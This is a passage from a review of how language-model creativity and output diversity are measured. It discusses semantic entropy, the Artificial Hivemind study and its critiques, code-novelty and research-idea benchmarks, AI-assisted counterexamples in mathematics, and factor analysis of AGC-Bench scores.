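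The grouping is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report the small model's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. If the small model wrongly separated one in five pairs of equivalent answers, a model that repeated one idea ten times would average about two groups instead of one. A score near two could therefore reflect grouping errors as much as variety.

### Semantic entropy

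The number of groups ignores their sizes. The key example would still have three groups if the answers had split four, three and three, although the model would then be much less predictable. Semantic entropy, which is Shannon entropy applied to the groups, takes the sizes into account:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability that the model's answer belongs to group C. If we estimate P(C) as the share of answers in group C and use natural logarithms, a split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and four, three and three gives 1.09. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30.

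In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect made-up facts. When a question has one right answer, a model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), Tan, Choy and colleagues apply the same measure to tasks with many good answers, where they interpret variation as a sign of breadth.

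In this test, a model writes its solution one step at a time. At each step it produces ten candidates, and a program groups the candidates that imply one another. The program weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its candidates, computes the entropy across the groups, and adds the most probable candidate to the solution. The final score is the average entropy over all the steps, so it measures the variety of possible next steps, not of complete solutions.

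Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 50 practical problems solved with everyday objects. Three people judged which of two models had considered a broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for embedding similarity. This advantage is modest, given how few problems were tested.

On the full set of practical problems, 14 models had entropy scores between 1.96 and 2.19, and larger or newer models did not score higher. Tan and colleagues suggest that current training improves correctness without widening the search for ideas. But if they used natural logarithms, these scores are close to the maximum of 2.30, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Taking more than ten samples at each step would raise this maximum. The score also does not measure quality. Vicuna 7B, a small, old model, tied for the highest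 score, although a panel of model judges gave its solutions 0.00 for effectiveness.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study of output diversity is "Artificial Hivemind", by Jiang and colleagues. They sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, then computed embeddings for the answers and measured the cosine similarity of each pair (one minus the semantic distance). In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

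Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 71% to 82%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own distinct style and ideas.

The main example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, most answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

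### A stricter comparison

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues questioned what these similarities mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

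A better comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among 43 models' answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas from the text alone. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labeling. Similarity exceeded 0.8 for 32% of the pairs found by clustering and 20% of those found by labeling, so a similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

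Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas. (The 79% figure is not comparable, because it counts averages and not individual pairs.)

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how often models repeat an idea. Suppose every pair with the same idea exceeds 0.8, and pairs with different ideas do so 20% to 32% of the time. Then 43% to 52% of pairs must share an idea for 61.2% of all pairs to exceed 0.8. The true share would be higher if some pairs with the same idea fell below 0.8, and lower if a model's style made its different ideas look alike.

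Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time example with 15 newer models. Of 750 responses, 80.5% included "river", 18.4% "sculptor", 16.4% "pickpocket" and 13.6% "weaver". The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 responses offered several metaphors. These responses also produced much of the long tail of rarer metaphors. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used "river".

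The river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers, and weaving in only 3.3%. The reanalysis thus replaces two clusters with one dominant idea and many rare ones, which is hardly more varied. But time was also an unusually favourable example for showing low variety, because each model's own answers were more similar to one another on time than on any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

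The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, dated October 6, 2026, differs from the wording that its critics quote:

| Subject | Wording quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | "just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| How to increase variety | "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" | Training is "another crucial component" |

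The current version also describes its point of comparison as "not a matched baseline". Its abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect".

### Changing the prompt or the training

Only developers can retrain most models, but users can change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the two strongest, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

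Other experiments suggest that variety depends on the kind of prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to give unique answers had little effect. But when they asked for a different answer each time and kept the earlier ones in the conversation, three models gave answers about as varied as those of a group of human writers. The Alternate Uses Task works similarly, because the uses a model has already listed remain in its context. This method doesn't help when many people each ask once.

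Asking for something unusual can also produce a new common answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to name a fruit and got four different answers. Asking for an unusual fruit raised the number to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

Retraining may not be a simple fix either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the Infinity-Chat requests to versions of four models saved after successive stages of training. The answers were already similar after the first stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions from examples, and later stages increased the similarity only slightly. Most average similarities were above 0.7, but this alone is weak evidence because answers with different ideas often score that high too.

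Fortier and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They trained a base model, one that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 48% of the answers used a river, and the model had not learned the sandwich metaphor. It did learn it when they repeated it five to seven times in the training examples. They conclude that instruction training mostly brings out preferences that the model acquired earlier, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. If so, adding a few more varied examples during instruction training will not change much.

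### Whether models are growing alike

Better models may give less varied answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers than the smaller ones. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 13 languages and found that the models that translated better into a language also tended to give more uniform answers in it.

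The most direct evidence of a trend comes from Patel and colleagues, whose August 2026 study of 68 models found that lists of uses for objects had become more alike over three years. They also gave the models the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, and the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. This decline appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis but was much smaller than the decline for lists of uses.

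Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per request from each model, so they can't tell whether models' preferences have converged or each model has become more predictable. Suppose two models have the same favourite answer and each gives it half the time. Both will give it in 25% of comparisons. If each starts giving it 90% of the time, that rises to 81%, so their answers become more alike even though their favourite hasn't changed. Sampling each request many times would distinguish between the two explanations.

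Parikh's census asked models for one-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoids the need for embeddings. Each of the 96 prompts names a category, as in "Name a tree", and 105 models answered most of them eight times. Among 58 models from six major developers, newer releases tended to give more common answers (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were). Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but several of the newest Claude models became less so.

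Patel and colleagues compared models released around the same time, while Parikh compared each model with all the others, old and new. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that models' lists of uses have become more alike, but little evidence that their open-ended answers in general have.

### Comparisons with people

Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to their prompts, so their results can't show whether models vary less than people do. Other studies suggest they do. For 20 of Parikh's categories, psychologists had already recorded what American students named first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a tree, for example, the models named "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% for the students.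 One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did.

The comparison is inexact. The students answered around 2004 and listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word. Naming a tree also requires little creativity.

Davey and colleagues used 390 prompts closer to those of Jiang and colleagues, with about three human answers to each. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models with public weights. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque.

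The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect how similar they were to one another. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between one model's answers and those of several people. But Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for answers from different models, where it matters most. The cut also shortened most of the models' answers while leaving most of the human answers whole, and models may begin their answers more uniformly than they continue them.

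For a matched baseline, many people would answer Jiang and colleagues' prompts at about the same length as the models. Applying the same measures to both sets of answers would show how much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. It would also show whether people share the models' habit of comparing time to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. If 80% of people made it too, the models would only be reflecting ordinary usage, but if 30% did, the models would have narrowed it considerably. Three answers per prompt are too few to estimate such a share, but an estimate from 50 would usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true figure.

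Even with the baseline, researchers would still have to decide whether to compare a crowd of people with one model or with many. A single person asked for the same metaphor 50 times might also repeat themselves. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with several people, arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model.

Collecting the answers is difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts and paid contributors, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

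## Research ideas, mathematics and code judged by whether they work

A checker is a procedure that can test any answer, unlike an answer key, which stores the right ones. For example, a program can check whether two numbers are both prime and add up to 1,000 without a list of the pairs that do. Unexpected answers get the same credit as familiar ones, as long as they work. A checker doesn't measure novelty, so creativity tests that use one need a separate measure of it.

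Code is easy to check. Software runs the model's program on sample inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. It doesn't check how the program works, so two very different programs can both pass. The check is imperfect, because a program that fails only on inputs outside the sample will also pass.

### Banning familiar techniques

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, built a test called NeoCoder from 199 problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest website. GPT-4 solved each problem and listed the techniques it had used, such as a for-loop (which repeats a step) or recursion (in which a function calls itself). The researchers then banned one of these techniques in the next version of the problem. They repeated this up to five times, so later versions require increasingly unusual programs.

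A solution scores only if it passes the tests and avoids every banned technique. Its score is then the share of its techniques that appear in none of 30 correct human solutions to the same problem:

score = (passes the tests: 1 or 0) × (obeys the bans: 1 or 0) × (new techniques / all techniques)

Suppose a program uses three techniques and only recursion is missing from the human solutions. It scores 1/3 if it works and obeys the bans, and zero otherwise. These are the averages for a version of GPT-4 from late 2023:

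| Techniques banned | Works and obeys the bans | New techniques, all solutions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 15.3% | 0% |

With more bans, GPT-4's programs became more unusual but worked less often, which Lu and colleagues describe as a trade-off. This trade-off doesn't seem to apply to individual programs. Dividing the combined score by the share of valid solutions gives the average novelty of the valid ones, which is 6% with no bans, 17% with one and 25% with two. The valid programs were therefore more unusual than the failures, although only about seven were valid with two bans.

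"New" is a modest claim here, because recursion is a standard technique that did not appear in 30 human solutions. All the problems come from the site's easiest level, where a for-loop is often the sensible choice, so a program can earn points for doing a simple job in an awkward way. When Hou and colleagues reused these problems in CreativityPrism, they kept separate scores for valid and new solutions, which at least shows when a model's solutions are unusual but wrong.

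### Working code multiplied by novelty

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of creativity that Boden distinguished: combining familiar ideas and exploring the possibilities within a set of rules. For each of the 1,308 combination problems, GPT-4.1 merged code from different fields into one program. The researchers ran the program to confirm that it worked, then had the model write a problem that the program would solve. For each of the 551 exploration problems, a model added restrictions one at a time, each meant to rule out the previous solution, until an attempt to solve the problem failed.

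The score is the average of quality times novelty. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty compares the program with another one, which is an unrestricted solution for exploration problems and each of the original pieces of code for combination problems:

novelty = (1 − cosine of the two embeddings) + (1 − share of four-character sequences in common)

Suppose the cosine is 0.8 and the programs share 30% of their four-character sequences. The novelty is (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.3) = 0.9, so the program scores 0.9 if it works and zero if it doesn't. The second term is meant to catch near-copies, but a model could also raise it by renaming all the variables.

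Experts ranked a sample of solutions by creativity, and their rankings correlated at 0.78 with the automatic ones. Three experts also checked 300 of the problems and found 89.1% valid, so a good program could fail because the problem itself is faulty. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, solved fewer than 60% of either kind of problem.

Wang and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models solved more problems, which raised their overall creativity scores, but their novelty fell or levelled off. The researchers call this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that larger models follow the common patterns in their training data more closely.

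There is another possible explanation. The published novelty averages include programs that don't work, and a small model's broken code may look novel simply because it is wrong. Dividing the creativity score by the pass rate gives the novelty of the working programs alone. The necessary figures are available for two models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Combination: pass rate | 9.2% | 36.4% |
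| Novelty, all programs | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Novelty, working programs | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| Exploration: pass rate | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| Novelty, all programs | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Novelty, working programs | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The more accurate model's working programs were less novel on combination problems and more novel on exploration problems. Comparing two models from different companies isn't enough to tell whether larger models diverge less when they are right or just make fewer mistakes, but the same calculation for all six Qwen2.5 models would show which is true.

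### Research ideas from a single keyword

A computer can test a program in seconds, but testing a research idea can take months. According to *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025), open-ended tasks leave room for new ideas but make it hard to tell whether the ideas are useful, while tasks with a clear test of success limit the possible solutions. Most benchmarks of research ideas use open-ended tasks and rely on opinions of the ideas instead of experiments.

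*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiveIdeaBench, in which a model receives a single scientific keyword, such as "ecotoxicology", and proposes ideas of up to 100 words. The benchmark uses 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. The model must rely on its own knowledge because the prompt gives it no paper to extend.

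Ten models form the panel of judges. According to *SciAtlas* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, a panel member may not judge its own ideas. Three judges score each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity. For fluency, a judge compares the ideas for one keyword and grades them from D (1 point), if they are academically identical, to A (10 points), if they address completely different problems.

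Ruan and colleagues calculate the fifth score, flexibility, by averaging the other four scores for each keyword and taking the 30th percentile of those averages, so a model does well if it is reasonably good in most fields. Flexibility therefore adds no new observations and partly counts the other scores twice. It also differs from Guilford's flexibility, which is a count of categories.

Among 41 models, LiveIdeaBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability (0.357, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.62). QwQ-32B-preview ranked eighth for ideas but fourth from last for general ability. Ruan and colleagues conclude that generating ideas is a distinct capability.

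The scores may also reflect what the judges like. Averaging over the thousands of ideas each model produced removes most random variation, but not the effect of a taste the judges share. The judges also have to guess whether an idea is feasible, and they may misjudge ideas outside their knowledge. The researchers compared the panel with human experts and found encouraging agreement, particularly on originality, but only for partial differential equations. Length was not a serious problem, as its correlation with quality was only 0.089, probably partly because of the word limit.

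In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and write research proposals, then compared these with papers published in the same fields in 2026 instead of relying on opinion. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models matched the broad directions of the published work fairly well but did much worse on specific approaches. The method is a good test of whether a model can anticipate a field. As a test of creativity, it has the same weakness as other tests with an answer key, because an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would score badly.

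### Ideas before and after the experiments

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University, is the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and models. In the study, 79 researchers reviewed three sets of 49 ideas without knowing their source. Experts in natural language processing wrote the first set, a model wrote the second, and a person chose the best of the model's ideas for the third.

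In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts'. On ten-point scales, the model's unselected ideas scored 0.30 lower for feasibility and 0.14 higher overall, but either difference could easily be due to chance. When a person had selected the model's ideas, their overall advantage was 0.61, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

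Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 new reviewers judged the papers and code without knowing who had thought of each idea.

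| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. The study's main result is that the model's scores fell significantly more. The human lead at the end is less certain. It is significant on three of the four measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. When the reviews are averaged for each idea, none of the final differences is significant.

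When reviewers read only the proposals, they often assumed that an idea would work. Once they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that didn't help. Some of the model's plans were also unrealistic. Six called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

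The second group of reviewers does not seem to have been simply stricter, because that would have lowered the human ideas' scores too, and three of their four averages barely moved. Scientists' standards can shift between rounds, a possibility that *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) investigates by having the same people rate the same idea twice.

The fall in novelty is the most interesting result for creativity tests because it shows that a novelty rating based on a proposal can change by a full point when the method stays essentially the same. Reviewers may have recognized similarities to earlier work once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have influenced their view of everything else.

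All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, chosen because a researcher could test them within three months. They came from a model that is now old. The study supports the claim that proposals are hard to judge more strongly than the claim that current models' ideas fail in practice.

### Scientists rate ideas based on their own papers

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), replaced general reviewers with scientists who had studied each problem themselves. It invited the researchers behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Then 26 models saw only the puzzle and background and proposed their own hypotheses.

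Each scientist received five of these and rated each one from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Models without a separate reasoning stage proposed hypotheses similar to one another, which fits the earlier evidence of low output diversity. But the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those from the papers' authors. Bao and colleagues measured each hypothesis by its displacement from its own puzzle's embedding, so that differences between the papers' topics would not count as variety. Each model proposed only as many hypotheses as the authors had, so the result doesn't show how often one model would repeat itself over many requests.

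The models almost never proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that something has no effect and can be surprising if most people expect an effect. Authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Authors had an advantage, because they might already have had preliminary results. But giving the models the paper's introduction or access to the web did not close the gap, so missing background is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

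The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis was more strongly associated with how probable they thought it was than with its novelty or feasibility. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they considered these less novel. A benchmark that measured creativity by willingness to pursue an idea would therefore mostly reward safe ideas. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses even when they rated them just as highly.

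The raters knew that the ideas came from AI and did not rate any human ideas for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether scientists would prefer the models' hypotheses to their colleagues'.

Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to test automatic evaluators. Three model judges received the same instructions as the scientists, but none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The judges gave most hypotheses fairly high scores, while the scientists scored weak ones harshly. Two judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36. Because no scientist rated both kinds, nobody knows whether that preference was wrong.

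Measures based on unusual wording, embeddings or predictability did little better than chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses. A Qwen3-14B model trained on scientists' ratings did better, picking correctly 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science.

Bao and colleagues note that this exceeds the 61% agreement between independent reviewers at academic conferences, but those reviewers were judging whole papers, which is a different task. Each scientist in the survey rated ideas about their own paper, so there is no measure of how closely two experts would agree on the same hypothesis. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the judges' poor performance reflects their own errors rather than disagreement among experts.

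### AI systems that test their own ideas

Models can now run many of their own experiments, which makes ideas in some fields easier to check. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from Nature Portfolio, describes a test by Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton. The group gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two computer-science papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the system's attempts.

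The system ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors gave its work two out of six points on one question and one out of six on the other. The system settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when its methods failed. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors already had their own answers, which may have made them harder to impress.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026) describes a much larger project, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that had produced them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before they published the study.

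The AI agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). The choice of subject may have made the research less novel. Most experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters so that anyone could check the results by running the code, but this size limit also restricted the questions the agents could study.

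### Two conjectures disproved in 2026

Mathematics allows much more ambitious ideas to be checked. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. The conjecture is about functions that turn a list of several numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can always undo the first.

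The mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in full on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With u = 1 + xy, the function turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- first: u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the function has no inverse. A reader can confirm the shared output with school arithmetic, and computer algebra can confirm the determinant in moments.

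Finding the example was much harder than checking it. For a function this complicated, more than a thousand terms in the determinant could have been non-zero, and all of them had to vanish. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find such a function.

Mathematicians later found a more intuitive explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Any of a typical cubic's three factors can be the linear one, so three different pairs give the same cubic. A small change to one pair moves its linear factor only slightly, so that factor isn't confused with the other two. The function can therefore be undone locally but not globally. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of this construction is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

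Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result in a social media post that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes as very casual. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published checks in a second system, Lean, on the day of the announcement. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

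Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. These experts were judging whether an argument was correct, which leaves much less room for taste than judging the novelty of a research proposal.

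Both results meet the standard definition of creativity because they were new and settled the questions they addressed. They were new to everyone, which makes them historically creative in Boden's sense. No model could have copied the answers from its training data, which is a concern with old puzzles. A single valid counterexample refutes the claim that AI systems can only repeat known mathematics, but it doesn't show how the model found the idea or how much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the problem and guided the work.

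### Counting successes without counting attempts

A benchmark score requires a fixed set of problems and a record of every failure, but famous discoveries are reported without either. Suppose one system can solve one open problem in a thousand and its developers try it on a thousand. The chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A second system that can solve one in ten has almost the same chance, 65%, after ten attempts. Both might produce one celebrated result, although the second is a hundred times as reliable.

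The problems are also unrepresentative. Developers may choose problems that suit their models, and a conjecture that one explicit example can refute is especially convenient because the answer is easy to check. Success on such problems is weak evidence of how a model would do on work that needs a new theory, or in fields where an experiment takes years. One discovery also doesn't show whether a system has a wide range of ideas.

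Researchers could get a fairer measure by publishing a list of open problems in advance, giving every system the same amount of computing, and reporting every attempt and any human help. They could drop each problem once somebody solved it, because later models might be trained on the published solution.

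## Whether the scores agree with each other and predict creative work

If creativity tests measure a common ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the others, and a quick word test might replace slower assessments of stories or research ideas. Two studies from 2026 checked this on dozens of models. Beaty and colleagues found that one factor explained most of the differences between models on AGC-Bench. Schapiro and colleagues found that no word test predicts every kind of creative performance, and that some tests predict creative performance only because they track general capability.

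### One factor across six domains

Beaty and colleagues ran 83 models on 67 text datasets from AGC-Bench, using up to 50 items from each dataset. They converted the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the group average, and averaged these within six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. AGC-Bench also includes 11 multimodal datasets, but the paper reports no results for them.

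Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Each of the six domain scores in AGC-Bench contributes one unit of variance, for a total of six. The largest factor would account for not much more than one unit if the domains were unrelated, and for all six if they ranked the models identically, with the same gaps. It actually accounted for 4.89 units, or 81.5%, and no other factor exceeded 0.47. In random data of the same size, the largest factor was below 1.53 in 95% of 1,000 trials.

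Each of the six domains had a loading, or correlation with the factor, between 0.87 and 0.94, so none was an outlier. Beaty and colleagues call the factor *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests.

These figures describe domain averages, which agree more closely than single tests do. Six domains would produce a factor of 4.89 units if every pair correlated at 0.78, since (4.89 − 1) / 5 = 0.78. Each domain average covers about 11 datasets. By the formula given earlier for averaging raters, two such averages would correlate at 0.78 even if any two single datasets correlated at only 0.24. A model's average over many writing tasks can therefore predict its average over many humour tasks, even if one writing test is a weak predictor of one humour test.

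Even with this factor, a model can do much better in one domain than in the others. Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but tenth overall, and it was not in the top five of any other domain.

### Correcting for lenient judges

In the 24 benchmarks that use a model judge, a model's score could depend on which judge it gets. Beaty and colleagues used three judges and had two of them rate each of 92,080 responses. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates the quality of each response and the severity of each judge together:

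P(judge gives at least mark k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, βₖ is the quality at which this judge has an even chance of giving mark k or higher, and α is how sharply the judge separates good responses from bad ones. A lenient judge has low values of β.

GPT-4.1 mini had an overall severity of −0.90, Grok 4.1 Fast −0.46 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.04. If these are the judges' thresholds for a mark of 4 and α is 1, a response of average quality (θ = 0) has a 71% chance of getting at least a 4 from GPT-4.1 mini, 61% from Grok and 49% from Gemini. The statistical model allows for this, so a 4 from GPT-4.1 mini counts for less than a 4 from Gemini.

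The correction barely changed the models' rankings, which correlated at 0.95 before and after. Some evidence suggests that the judges also share a preference that the correction doesn't remove. Beaty and colleagues trained a smaller judge, AGC-Judge, on 48,299 of the corrected ratings and tested it on 718 short stories that people had already rated. People gave human-written stories an average of 2.93 out of 5 and GPT-4's stories 2.94, while AGC-Judge gave them 2.47 and 2.98. AGC-Judge was trained only on model-written responses, which may explain part of the gap.

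The main factor explained 73.6% of the variance on datasets scored by a formula, such as exact match, so the model judges did not create it. Their shared biases could still make the domains look more alike than they are, and the factor explained more of the variance, 85.5%, on the datasets they scored.

### Creativity or general capability

A single factor might just be general capability. AGC-Bench scores correlated at 0.62 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, across 57 models, and at 0.55 with scores on an abstract reasoning test across 82 models. In the abstract reasoning test, a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. The alphabet is shuffled so that memorized answers don't work.

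When Beaty and colleagues removed the part of each domain score that the letter puzzles could predict, the main factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance. They conclude that creativity is related to reasoning but separable from it. The letter puzzles are a weak control because they account for less than a third of the variation in AGC-Bench scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks, correlated with AGC-Bench at 0.77 across 74 models (another passage of the paper gives 0.69). Removing the part of each domain score that this index predicts would be a much harder test of the factor, but the paper does not report one.

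Better evidence of a separate ability comes from a task in which models judged people's work. They rated 1,862 responses, including poems, essays and solutions to everyday problems, that people had already rated. Models with higher AGC-Bench scores agreed more closely with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.66), though the correlation fell to 0.34 after controlling for reasoning and knowledge. But the results on cartoon captions suggest that recognizing creative work is a different skill from producing it.

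### Telling models to be creative

Beaty and colleagues also told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective", and in a separate experiment switched reasoning on or off in ten models. The creativity instruction had an effect of 1.40 on scores, compared with 0.34 for reasoning. They take this as evidence that the benchmark responds more to creativity than to reasoning.

Both effect sizes are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across models, so they depend on how consistent the change is as well as how large. An average gain of 0.1 points gives an effect of 2 if the gains have a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 0.2 if they have a standard deviation of 0.5. A ratio of four to one therefore does not mean that the instruction raised scores four times as much. With ten models, an effect of 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

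The choice of scores also favoured the instruction to be creative. Both experiments used five tasks, including alternate uses and short stories, and measured novelty and diversity with embeddings. Asking for creative answers should raise these scores almost by definition, while reasoning might improve an idea's usefulness, which the scores do not measure. A check for off-task answers found that 99.4% of the responses in the instruction experiment were valid, but it did not assess their quality.

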